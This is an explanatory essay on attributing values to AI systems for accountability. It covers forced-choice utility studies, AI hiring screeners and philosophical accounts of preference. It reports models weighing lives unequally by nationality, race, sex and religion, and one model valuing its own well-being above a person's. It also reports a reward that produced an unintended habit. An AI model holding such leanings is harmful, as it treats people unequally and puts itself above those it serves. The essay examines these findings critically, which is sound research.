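# Attributing preferences to AI systems for accountability without settling questions of mind

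## What does it mean to say an AI system has values?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from text and produces text. Companies use these models to answer questions, write software and sort job applications. Researchers who test them often find that they treat some groups of people better than others, and some researchers call such a pattern one of the model's "values". Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether the word fits, and about whether anyone has to settle that question before holding a person or company responsible for the harm.

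*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this rate from the model's answers to many questions that described two states of the world, asked which it would prefer and allowed only the reply "A" or "B". Critics answered that GPT-4o had only picked letters on a multiple-choice test, not rationed medicine or advised an army. A person made to choose between two strange options would also pick one, and the choice might reveal little about what that person would do in an emergency.

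The two sides are partly talking about different things, because the finding raises three questions. The first is whether GPT-4o has a mind, in the sense that it wants things or feels anything. No one can tell from the letters, since a program with no inner life could produce the same ones.

Researchers do not need a theory of mind to test whether an AI system's behaviour shows a stable preference. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar choices to five other models during tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. When the task changed, the broad ranking of outcomes held, but the exchange rates between them shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Stability therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and it depends on whether one looks at the ranking or the exchange rates.

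The third question is who must answer for the effects when people rely on a model. It concerns people and institutions, and it can become urgent while the other two are still open. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all of the largest American firms use, must face a class action. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the claimants allege that the company's algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The critics' complaint about multiple-choice tests has much less force here, because some products only have to give a one-word answer. If a screening program replies "no" to an application, the applicant is rejected unless a person overrules it.

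### How a model acquires a tendency nobody chose

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. Engineers train the model by adjusting these weights rather than writing its behaviour line by line.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the usual stages of building an AI system. Developers first collect and filter an immense amount of material, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model predicts this material piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. After billions or trillions of examples, the developers have a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text. Post-training then makes it into something people can use. Developers may train it further on chosen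 examples (supervised fine-tuning), or have it produce answers and reward the ones people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Finally, they combine the model with other parts, such as filters, a chat window and web access. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system OpenAI built around it and other models.

An AI system can pick up an unwanted tendency from its training data. If certain names appear more often beside certain jobs in the training text, the system's weights can come to reflect that association even though nobody wrote a rule about names. The text also comes from many kinds of writers in uneven proportions. Trhlik and colleagues point out that Reddit's users are far from representative of the wider population.

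Rewards are another route, and OpenAI has documented a harmless case. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select at the time, produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward for playful language, which turned out to favour mentions of creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that the company checked, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them.

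The case is useful because the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, the only one to which developers had applied the reward. Mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that personality. OpenAI attributes the spread to a loop in which rewarded answers contained the word, the model produced it more often, and some of its answers went back into the training data. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5's training had already begun, and that model also showed the habit.

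AI hiring decisions can shift between model generations. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models as screeners of job applicants. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, put forward applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with typically Black names. The thirteen later models showed either no clear gap or a gap in the opposite direction, of up to 3.01 points. The researchers suspect that changes in post-training caused the reversal. That is plausible, but they measured only what the models did and could not see how developers had trained them. Developers publish little about their methods, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company chose a tendency, tolerated it or never noticed it.

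### Disparities and preferences

An output disparity is a repeatable difference in how a model treats people or groups when the relevant facts are the same. The term describes results, whatever their cause.

Auditors often hold the facts constant by writing pairs of applications that differ only in the name at the top. Gao and colleagues gave each model 24,024 such pairs, one application at a time, and asked for a "yes" or a "no". GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. The name made no difference to the decision in the other 94 per cent of pairs, so a disparity can be real as a pattern even when almost no single case shows it.

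Repeatable results are hard to get because a model comparing two candidates may favour whichever one comes first. An auditor who happens to list one group first may then mistake this for a preference for that group. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of hiring systems in India, cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order preferences rivalled the demographic effects being measured. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman (2026) gave models equally qualified candidates to rank and found that the models often failed to abstain. They also selected from demographic groups at different rates, occasionally favouring groups that have historically faced discrimination.

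A disparity is not the same as a preference, and preferences come in two kinds. A stated preference is a model's answer when someone asks what it prefers. A revealed preference is what its choices favour during a task when nobody has asked about its preferences. By these definitions, the ten-to-one figure rests on stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method that way, although in the paper's conference version they also write of "revealed preferences" when they discuss answers to the same questions. The hiring audit also collects one-word replies, but it measures revealed preferences because its question is about an applicant rather than the model's preference.

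Stated preferences can conflict with one another. Mazeika and colleagues observe that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked outright, yet a ranking emerges from its answers to many paired questions.

It also matters whether a value is attributed to the trained model, the character that the model presents to users, a single conversation or the whole deployed system, because one may have a preference that another lacks. When GPT-5.5 kept bringing up goblins in OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction against them and also published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The model's weights are the same with or without the instruction, so whether the system has a fondness for goblins depends on whether one means the model or the product.

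### A screener that favours one group

In a hypothetical case, an employer uses a CV screener that a vendor built on a developer's language model. One thousand people from group A and one thousand equally qualified people from group B apply. The screener recommends 600 applicants from group A and 420 from group B.

| | Applicants | Recommended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
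| Group B | 1,000 | 420 | 42% |

The gap is 18 percentage points, so at group A's rate, another 180 people from group B would have gone through. Suppose too that the gap recurs with every new batch of applicants, that neither the developer, the vendor nor the employer asked for it, and that when someone asks the model, its output is that it has no preference between the groups. There is then an output disparity, a stated preference for neither group and a revealed preference for group A, though nobody knows whether the model has a mind.

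The numbers are larger than they would be in real life. Among the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested, the widest racial gap was about 3 percentage points, and the widest gap between the sexes was 5.8, in favour of women. But small gaps add up. If 100,000 people from one group apply through the same software, a gap of 3 points means that 3,000 fewer of them are recommended.

Accountability means that someone must explain a harm, answer for it, correct it and, where due, compensate for it. To explain the screener's gap, someone has to find out why equally qualified people fared differently and tell the applicants. To answer for it, a particular company or official has to face the applicants, a regulator or a court and accept a judgement. Correcting it means changing the screener or withdrawing it. The screener rejected 580 people from group B, of whom 400 would have been rejected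 even at group A's rate. Compensating the other 180 is difficult because all the applicants were equally qualified, so there may be no way to tell which 180 were rejected because of the gap.

One duty can be met without the others. OpenAI explained its goblin problem and began correcting it, but owed nobody money. An employer could compensate rejected applicants even if the vendor still didn't know what had gone wrong.

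### Four answers

Should the screener's gap count as one of the model's values when the aim is to hold someone accountable and correct the gap?

Some researchers think AI systems really do have values. The Center for AI Safety, the research organisation behind *Utility Engineering*, writes in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48* that models have "implicit, structured worldviews that influence their decision-making". On this view, if a model's leaning towards group A fits a coherent pattern of choices, it belongs to an internal value system that engineers can measure and rewrite.

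Others attribute values to the screener for practical reasons. They treat it as if it favoured group A because this predicts what it will do with the next thousand CVs and helps people decide what to change. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the "intentional stance". People who attribute values this way leave open whether any real mental state lies behind the pattern.

People who think only effects matter hold that the figures 600 and 420 need justifying, whatever produced them. American law already takes this approach to some disparities under the doctrine of disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent. Gao and colleagues judge their models similarly, holding that a screener fails a basic requirement of equal treatment if it systematically favours either group.

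Deflationists think it is a mistake to say that an AI system has values, because they consider it wrong or unwarranted to attribute mental states to language models. Trhlik and colleagues share some of this doubt. They find no obvious support for an "anthropomorphic premise" in how developers build the models, but they still speak of preferences that vary with context. A strict deflationist would call the screener's gap a software fault and would look for values only among the people who made, sold and used the screener.

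## Can a system have preferences whatever is true of its mind?

One philosophical defence of saying that the CV screener prefers group A is that this description helps people predict its behaviour. The defence began with computer chess.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers a person trying to predict a chess computer's next move. Taking the "physical stance", the player would work from the state of the machine's parts and the laws of nature. In principle this would predict every move, but there are far too many parts to track, so people mostly use this stance to explain breakdowns, such as a computer not responding because it is unplugged. Taking the "design stance", the player follows the program's instructions and assumes that every component works as designed. This takes less effort, but it fails if the machine malfunctions. By 1971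 the best chess programs had also become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

The player can still take the "intentional stance", which means treating the computer as having goals, such as checkmate, and information, such as where the pieces stand. The player then works out the most rational move and expects the computer to make it. This method assumes that the program is well designed for its goals, so a weakness in the design can make the prediction wrong. Dennett argued that the method often works when no other is practical.

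Dennett thought that doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires were "misplaced". The player will predict the same move whether they reason about the computer's beliefs or its stored information. The choice of stance is practical and can change with a person's role. The computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning it takes the design stance and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. People who deal with the screener can also take different stances without contradicting each other. A careers adviser may only need to know that it favours group A, while an engineer who has to remove the gap needs to know how training produced it.

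### When a pattern is real

Usefulness alone would be a weak defence, since many people also find astrology useful. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes a stricter test, under which a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, even if nobody has found that description yet. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular bars, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones, a much shorter message can describe it by giving the rule and listing any dots that break it. As random specks cover more of the picture, the list of exceptions grows, until the message is no shorter than the full list.

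Dennett then applied the idea to the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off at each tick depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. An observer who applies this rule square by square will never make a mistake. But someone could in principle build a chess computer out of the squares, and an observer who recognised it could predict its play by working out White's best move instead of updating trillions of squares over several hundred thousand ticks. This shortcut sometimes fails, because the program may play badly, but it saves so much work that the errors may be worth accepting. Astrology has no comparable record of prediction, and Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns, though people have by selling them.

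The gap in the screener's recommendation rates narrowly passes the test. Listing its 2,000 decisions takes 2,000 bits, one for each "yes" or "no". An efficient code uses fewer bits for likelier outcomes, so someone who knows that the screener recommends 60 per cent of group A and 42 per cent of group B can shorten the list to about 1,952 bits. Stating the two rates takes about ten more. The gap is therefore a real pattern in the results, but the calculation involves no goal. Attributing a preference to the screener is justified only if it helps predict something that the two rates don't.

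### From a method of prediction to a theory of belief

Interpretivism is a theory of what belief is, so it makes claims about which things really have beliefs, whereas *Intentional Systems* does not claim that a chess computer really has them. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a 2024 paper on whether language models have attitudes of their own, gives a rough version of interpretivism: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. This condition includes people and excludes apples. Donald Davidson and David Lewis are among the best-known interpretivists. In 1974 Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a person could work out what that person believed and wanted. Dennett later took a stronger position than he had in *Intentional Systems*. *AI Wellbeing*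 (2025) quotes his 1981 remark that anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

Interpretivists disagree about what happens when two interpretations fit the same behaviour. Davidson compared them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales that describe the same temperature. But Dennett thought that two observers could attribute different beliefs to someone and make different predictions, each with a good record overall, and that no further fact would show that either had found the person's real beliefs.

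Two auditors could disagree in this way about the screener. One might say that it wants to recommend people from group A, and the other that it wants to recommend the best applicants but mistakenly believes that group A's are better. Both accounts predict the gap, because behaviour depends on beliefs and desires together. To tell the accounts apart, the auditors could give the screener test results showing that the applicants are equally able. The gap should shrink if the screener had a mistaken belief, but stay about the same if it wants to favour group A. If the gap shrinks for some jobs and not for others, there may be no single right answer, but the engineers would still learn where better information helps.

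It is also unclear how well language models meet the interpretivists' condition. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* argues that when a model uses a new name to refer to something, it is easier to explain this by attributing intentions to the model than by describing its internal workings. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), were more cautious. They asked whether models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals, and concluded that behaviour in games was suggestive but not decisive evidence.

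In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2026) notes that most philosophers do not think the right sort of behaviour is enough for belief. He therefore defines terms that let us interpret a system's behaviour without assuming it has real beliefs or desires. A system has a quasi-belief that something is the case if it is behaviourally interpretable as believing it, under an appropriate interpretation scheme. It has a quasi-desire for something if it is behaviourally interpretable as desiring it, under such a scheme. Chalmers calls this view quasi-interpretivism.

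Interpretivists give exactly this condition for belief, but Chalmers stipulates it as the meaning of a new word and so makes no discovery about minds. A stipulation can be useless but cannot be false, though claims that use the new word can be. For example, the claim that the screener has a quasi-desire to favour group A is false if it recommends both groups at the same rate next month and every month after that.

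The definition leaves open whether a quasi-desire is also a genuine desire, whether the system is conscious and whether anyone owes it moral consideration. The prefix "quasi-" does not mean "fake", though some commentators worry that readers will think it does. Chalmers describes language models as "at least quasi-agents", which allows that they may be more. Other writers have extended the prefix to goals and values. A lasting tendency such as the screener's could naturally be called a "quasi-value", if a mental term is appropriate at all.

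The definition also does not specify which interpretation schemes are appropriate. This matters in practice because an interpreter who is allowed to invent a new desire for every decision can make sense of any record.

### Thermostats and chatbots

One might object that this makes it too easy for a system to have quasi-desires. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is cold, so an observer can interpret it as wanting the room to be warm. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, turned people's statements into questions, so an observer can interpret it as wanting to know more about them. Chalmers accepts that such simple systems have quasi-desires. By his definition, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-belief about the shape of the flat and a quasi-desire to cover the floor.

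DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. This is a serious problem for a theory of belief, which should not imply that thermostats have beliefs. It is less of a problem for a stipulated definition of preference, because applying the definition to a thermostat does not imply that the thermostat has a mind. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a mathematical treatment of systems that behave as if they were agents, recommends studying thermostats alongside more complicated systems, whether or not thermostats lack something that true agents have.

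For accountability, though, another form of the objection is harder to answer. If every machine with a regular output has a quasi-value, a regulator who already knows the screener's two recommendation rates learns nothing from being told that the screener has one. The term is worth using only if it helps someone predict what will happen in new cases or decide what to repair.

Some critics think language models are too erratic for even this modest use, since a single instruction to play a villain can reverse many of their apparent preferences. Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough, and that a model may have quasi-desires in some areas and none in others. The results from Trhlik and colleagues partly support him, because an auditor could reasonably attribute to their models the broad ranking of outcomes, which held across tasks, and leave out the unstable exchange rates.

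### Measuring whether goals help

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) tried to calculate when it is useful to describe a system as having goals. They compared two kinds of description. A device description links inputs directly to outputs, as in "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually acts to reach it, as in "keep the temperature close to the setting". For a thermostat the two are about equally simple, so neither has a clear advantage. For the network that chose moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a device description would be an enormous list of weights, while an agent description needs only the goal of winning.

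To make the comparison exact, Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be under a weighted average of many agent descriptions (G) and under a weighted average of many device descriptions (D). If both kinds start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives:

Probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D)

One test of this calculation used a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's possible goals were the balloons, while a device followed a rule for each combination of its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because it was unlikely to have got there by chance. When it turned at every wall, the calculation classed it as a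 device because a simple rule predicted its path better, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

The result depends on which goals and rules the observer considers, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge by calling the probability subjective. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they tested the method only in small grids. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents this way even in principle, because one system usually has many interpretations. If that is right, it makes more sense to measure how much a goal helps than to sort systems into two classes.

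MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They start with a possible goal and predict how a system pursuing it would behave at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. For each level they choose the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes nothing apart from the goal. They then take whichever prediction fits best and compare it with random guessing. For a single decision the score is:

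MEG = maximum of E[log p(choice | situation) − log(1/n)]

Here *p* is the probability that a goal-based prediction assigns to the system's choice, *n* is the number of options, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

The paper's example is a mouse that has cheese on its left or its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Any system also scores 0 with respect to something it cannot affect, which rules out some implausible attributions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how much behaviour depends on the goal, regardless of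 direction.

In a simulated grid with a cliff, the score for a known goal fell when the researchers enlarged the target area. Many routes then led to success, so reaching the target was weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

### The screener's score

Suppose the employer interviews everyone the screener recommends, and an auditor proposes that the screener's goal is to get interviews for group A and keep group B out. The screener recommended 600 people from group A and rejected 580 from group B, so 1,180 of its 2,000 decisions, or 59 per cent, fit this goal. It scores about 0.016 out of a possible 0.69, far below the mouse that finds the cheese four times in five.

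Someone who knows only that the screener pursues the goal with an error rate of 41 per cent can also shorten the list of decisions no further than the two recommendation rates allow, to about 1,953 bits compared with 1,952. On this evidence the screener resembles the thermostat, because its behaviour can be described just as well without mentioning what it wants. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which proposes a different definition of an agent, notes that the approach of Orseau and colleagues has problems when a system has only a few possible behaviours, and a program that answers "yes" or "no" has about as few as a system can have.

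The score measures how well a goal predicts single decisions. With a gap of 3 percentage points, it would drop to about 0.0005, however many applicants the gap affected. A disparity with a low score can therefore still be harmful, and it would be a mistake for a regulator to use the score to measure injury.

More varied tests could show whether attributing a goal to the program helps predict its behaviour. *Discovering Agents* describes agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Auditors could tell the screener that "no" now sends an applicant to an interview and "yes" rejects them. If the program has merely linked group B's names with the word "no", group B will now get more of the interviews. If it switches its answers so that group A keeps its advantage, its behaviour depends on the outcome rather than the word. This test would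 not distinguish a desire to favour group A from a mistaken belief about ability, so the auditors would also need the test with equal results.

They could also have the same model rank candidates, draft references and suggest salaries. If group A did better in every task, a single quasi-value could replace a separate rule for each task, and it would predict what the model might do in an untested one. If the gap appeared only in the yes-or-no screening, "output disparity" would describe it just as well.

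The auditors would have to choose the outcomes carefully. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score depends heavily on which variables one measures. Any system that behaves consistently can look perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so they see little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. The auditors would do better to measure interviews or salaries. A system may also look aimless only because nobody measured what it was pursuing.

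### Values without desires

Philosophers of technology have another way to attribute values to machines, one that doesn't require desires or even quasi-desires. Many of them define a value as something that people have reason to promote or protect, such as safety. In this sense, a sea dike can embody safety without having any desires.

According to Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, an artefact embodies a value if its makers designed it for that value and using it serves the value because of that design. People build dikes to protect land from floods, and dikes do protect it, so they embody safety. A bread knife can kill someone, but it does not embody killing, because its makers designed it to cut bread.

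In later work on AI, van de Poel distinguishes the values designers intend, the values a system embodies and the values its use realises. A single fatal crash would not show that a self-driving car is unsafely designed, since misuse or freak conditions might have caused it. He also notes that a system that adapts after release can lose values its designers built into it.

Michael Klenk, another philosopher of technology, objects that people often cannot find out what a designer intended. A maker may choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and people cannot tell which from the finished object. If designers' intentions fixed an artefact's values, two physically identical objects could embody different values just because their makers had different aims. It would also be hard to see how an artefact's values could change when people put it to a new use.

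Klenk starts instead from affordances, which are the actions an object makes possible or easier for particular people in particular conditions. A chair affords sitting, though perhaps not to a small child. On his account, an artefact embodies a value if and only if it affords some group of people an ability that there is reason to welcome or oppose. An assault rifle makes killing easy, so it embodies a negative value even if nobody ever fires it. The account has trouble with weak affordances. Klenk admits that a very patient murderer could kill someone with a spoon, so he needs to show that a spoon embodies much less of this negative value than a rifle does.

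The two accounts can disagree about the screener. Suppose the vendor designed it to find the best applicants and nobody intended the gap. On van de Poel's account, it does not embody favouritism towards group A, because no one designed it for that. It does not embody fairness either, even if the vendor aimed at fairness, because using it does not produce fair results. The disparity is part of what the system realises in use. Van de Poel suggests that when an AI system unexpectedly discriminates, its designers may have to add fair treatment to the values they intend and redesign the system.

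On Klenk's account, the screener embodies a negative value even though the vendor is innocent. It enables an employer to turn away a disproportionate number of qualified people from group B while appearing to hold everyone to the same standard, and there is reason to oppose that ability. The argument works best when an employer might exploit the gap on purpose, because Klenk defines an affordance by what becomes more likely when someone aims at it. Most employers would not be aiming at the gap and might not know it existed. To cover them, Klenk would have to count harmful side effects as well as abilities, which seems a sensible extension but goes beyond his definition.

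Unintended disparities are probably not rare. Van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that AI systems are more prone to unintended effects than older technologies because they learn and evolve. The choice between the accounts also affects what a rejected applicant would have to prove. The applicant would need the vendor's records to show what the screener's designers intended, but an auditor can find out what the screener does by sending it more CVs.

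## What do forced-choice tests show about models' preferences?

Sending a screener more CVs shows how it treats applicants, but only in that task. Researchers who want a more general picture of a model often make it choose between two outcomes and don't let it decline or call them equal. Such a forced-choice test produced the ten-to-one rate between American and Japanese lives. How much we can conclude from that rate depends on how Mazeika and colleagues calculated it from a long list of one-letter answers.

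### From letters to utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, receiving ten dollars or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They paired these outcomes in A-or-B questions, asked each question several times in both orders, and calculated how often a model chose each outcome. A model might, for instance, choose the kayak over the ten dollars 69 per cent of the time.

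They then gave every outcome a utility, which is a number for how strongly the model favours it. They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which allows for inconsistent answers by treating each utility as a bell curve rather than a fixed value. The curve for outcome x has a mean, μx, and a variance, σx², which measures how widely it spreads. The probability that the model chooses x over y is:

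P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the standard function for turning a distance on a bell curve into a probability. It gives 50 per cent when the two means are equal and approaches 100 per cent as x's mean rises above the other. Suppose the kayak's mean is 0.5 higher than the ten dollars' mean and each variance is 0.5. The variances add up to 1, whose square root is also 1, so the probability is Φ(0.5/1), or 69 per cent. The researchers worked backwards from the percentages, looking for the means and variances that best reproduced them.

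Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, and the researchers asked about only some of them. If the fit is good, 1,000 numbers (a mean and a variance for each outcome) predict the answers for the rest. By Dennett's test, that would be a real pattern, and it would be more informative than the screener's two recommendation rates because it predicts answers to questions nobody has asked.

### From utilities to exchange rates

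Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so they don't directly show how many lives in one country equal one life in another. To find out, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives in each outcome and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here *N* is the number of lives, ln is the natural logarithm, *b* is the utility of a single life and *a* is the slope, which measures how much utility changes with the number of lives. Each doubling of *N* adds the same amount of utility, so going from one life to two adds as much as going from 100 to 200.

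The exchange rate is the pair of numbers at which two countries' curves reach the same height. At that point the fitted model chooses either option half the time. A rate of ten to one therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o always picks one Japanese life over nine American ones, only that it does so somewhat more often than not. If countries X and Y have the same slope, the rate is:

Lives in X equal to one life in Y = e^((bY − bX) / a)

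Because the slope is in the denominator of an exponent, a small change in it can change the rate greatly. The table below assumes that one life in Y has a utility 0.7 higher than one life in X and, as before, that each variance is 0.5.

| Slope *a* | Chooses one life in Y over one in X | Chooses ten lives in X over one in Y | Lives in X equal to one in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 67% | 4 |
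| 0.25 | 76% | 45% | 16 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 32% | 1,097 |

The model behaves the same way in every row when one life is set against one life. The rows differ only in how strongly it responds to numbers, and a weaker response produces a more extreme exchange rate. If a model's choices didn't depend on numbers at all, any leaning towards Y would produce an infinite rate. Small errors in the slope also matter, since a slope of 0.3 instead of 0.25 lowers the rate from 16 to 10.

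In the first version of *Utility Engineering*, the chart of how GPT-4o values the well-being of named people includes an exchange rate of 6.4 × 10²¹. The paper's utilities run from about −3 to 3, so a rate that large can only come from a curve that is almost flat. The researchers excluded named people whose data fitted the curve badly, but a flat curve can fit very well. In these results, the direction of a leaning is therefore more reliable than its size, and the percentages are more reliable than the exchange rates.

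### The main results and a repeat

Mazeika and colleagues ran their main test on 23 models and found that the more capable ones gave more coherent answers. These models produced fewer cycles, in which a model picks the first outcome over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. As models grew larger, the fitted utilities also predicted their choices more accurately and became more similar across developers. The researchers suspect that this similarity arises because developers train on overlapping data.

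The researchers also tried to read an outcome's utility from the internal activity of some of the models as they processed its description, using a simple formula called a linear probe. This barely worked in small models but worked almost as well as the fitted utilities in large ones. The result makes it harder to argue that the ranking is only an accident of how the researchers tallied the letters the models chose. It doesn't settle what the ranking is, though, because a model that had merely learned which events people welcome would also need to store that information.

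Coherence is also fairly easy to achieve on this list, because a model can avoid most cycles by getting the obvious comparisons right. Almost anyone would prefer a fall in global poverty to a mug, and a mug to an asteroid strike. A model could therefore have a very coherent ranking overall and still answer erratically when comparing lives in two countries, which are the comparisons behind the accusation of bias.

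On those comparisons, GPT-4o favoured Nigerian lives most and American lives least, with Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan and four European countries in between. Pirate Wires, an online magazine, puts the exchange rate at roughly 20 American lives to one Nigerian life. In a similar test on religion, GPT-4o traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

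Pirate Wires was republishing work by the blogger Arctotherium, who used a similar method in October 2025 on newer models from several companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that saving a white person from terminal illness was worth an eighth as much as saving a black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5's choices gave nearly equal value to people of other races but only a twentieth as much to white people. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, gave almost the same results as GPT-5. The models also favoured women over men, with one woman worth about 1.5 men in Claude Haiku 4.5's choices and 4.35 in GPT-5 Mini's. Only Grok 4 Fast, made by Elon Musk's xAI, gave nearly equal value to people across both race and sex.

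Arctotherium believed that xAI had achieved this on purpose and doubted that the other companies had intended their models' leanings. The agreement between American and Chinese models suggests that the pattern is not just one company's mistake. But the repeat has the same weakness as the original method, because a rate of one to twenty could come from either a strong leaning or a weak one in a model whose choices depend little on the numbers.

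### News or a choice?

Critics also questioned how the models interpreted the prompt, which asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. One critic argued that GPT-4o-mini seemed to treat this as a choice between two pieces of news about events outside its control. For example, one question offers a choice between 600 Christians surviving a terminal illness and 500 Muslims surviving one. If these are news reports, neither implies that the other group dies.

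The difference matters because people can prefer one piece of news without wanting to act on that preference. A doctor might be especially glad to hear that ten patients recovered in a country with few hospitals, because their chances were so poor. The same doctor could still treat every patient equally.

Mantas Mazeika, the paper's lead author, replied that his team had deliberately designed the question this way. They wanted models to compare two states of the world against an assumed baseline, and did not mean the options to exclude each other. They had also worried that models might be considering the quality of health care in different countries, so they added the words "who would otherwise die" as a check. Mazeika argued that this wording did make clear that only one group could be saved.

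The critic pointed out that these replies conflict. If the options don't exclude each other, the answers show which news the model prefers, and the paper shouldn't describe GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" one country's lives for another's. If the options do exclude each other, the word "trade" is fairer, but the test isn't the one the researchers said they had designed. The criticism of the word "trade" seems right, but it doesn't explain why the model so consistently prefers good news about one nationality, which an even-handed model would have little reason to do.

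### Order and wording

Mazeika and colleagues combined the answers from both orders to cancel out a model's habit of favouring one position. A model that always picked "A" would then choose each option in a pair 50 per cent of the time, and the fitted utilities would represent it as indifferent between the two.

Averaging a model's choices over both orders cancels the effect of order, but it also hides how large that effect is. Suppose one model chooses the kayak 69 per cent of the time in either position. Another chooses it 98 per cent of the time when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second, which also averages 69 per cent. The two models get the same utilities, although the second model's choice depends mostly on which option comes first. If a product always lists applicants in the same order, the average will be a poor guide to that model's choices. The problem isn't rare.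 When Trhlik and colleagues had models compare countries in both orders, the models made the same choice in only about 80 per cent of trials.

Wording can matter even more. In Arctotherium's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other group on the list and over 40 times as much as native-born Americans. It ranked "illegal aliens", a phrase that describes largely the same people, second from bottom and below native-born Americans, so the change in wording reduced its valuation by a factor of more than 40.

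This seems more likely to reflect the tone of the writing in which the phrases appear than a value that Haiku places on a group of people. One phrase may appear mostly in sympathetic writing and the other mostly in hostile writing. The results on race and sex may have the same explanation, because "white people" and "men" may also carry associations from the arguments in which people use those words. An auditor could test this by describing each group in several ways, for example as "mothers" and "fathers" as well as "women" and "men", and seeing which leanings remain.

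A model's leaning can do harm even if it depends on wording. American immigration statutes use the word "alien", so a model that sorts government files might treat people worse than one that sorts a charity's files, which describe the same people in different words. Changing the wording of the government files might fix the disparity.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results depended on superficial features of the question. They translated it into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. They also placed it after long records of software work. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked the outcomes similarly each time. But these checks compared whole lists of outcomes. The correlation across a list that runs from mass death to free mugs can remain high even if the order of seven countries in the middle changes completely.

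### A neutral option and time to reason

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether GPT-4o's ranking of countries depended on the lack of a neutral answer. They used the same 11 countries, compared every pair in both directions and repeated the exercise three times. In one version, the model rated its preference on a four-point scale, so it had to lean one way. The other had a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

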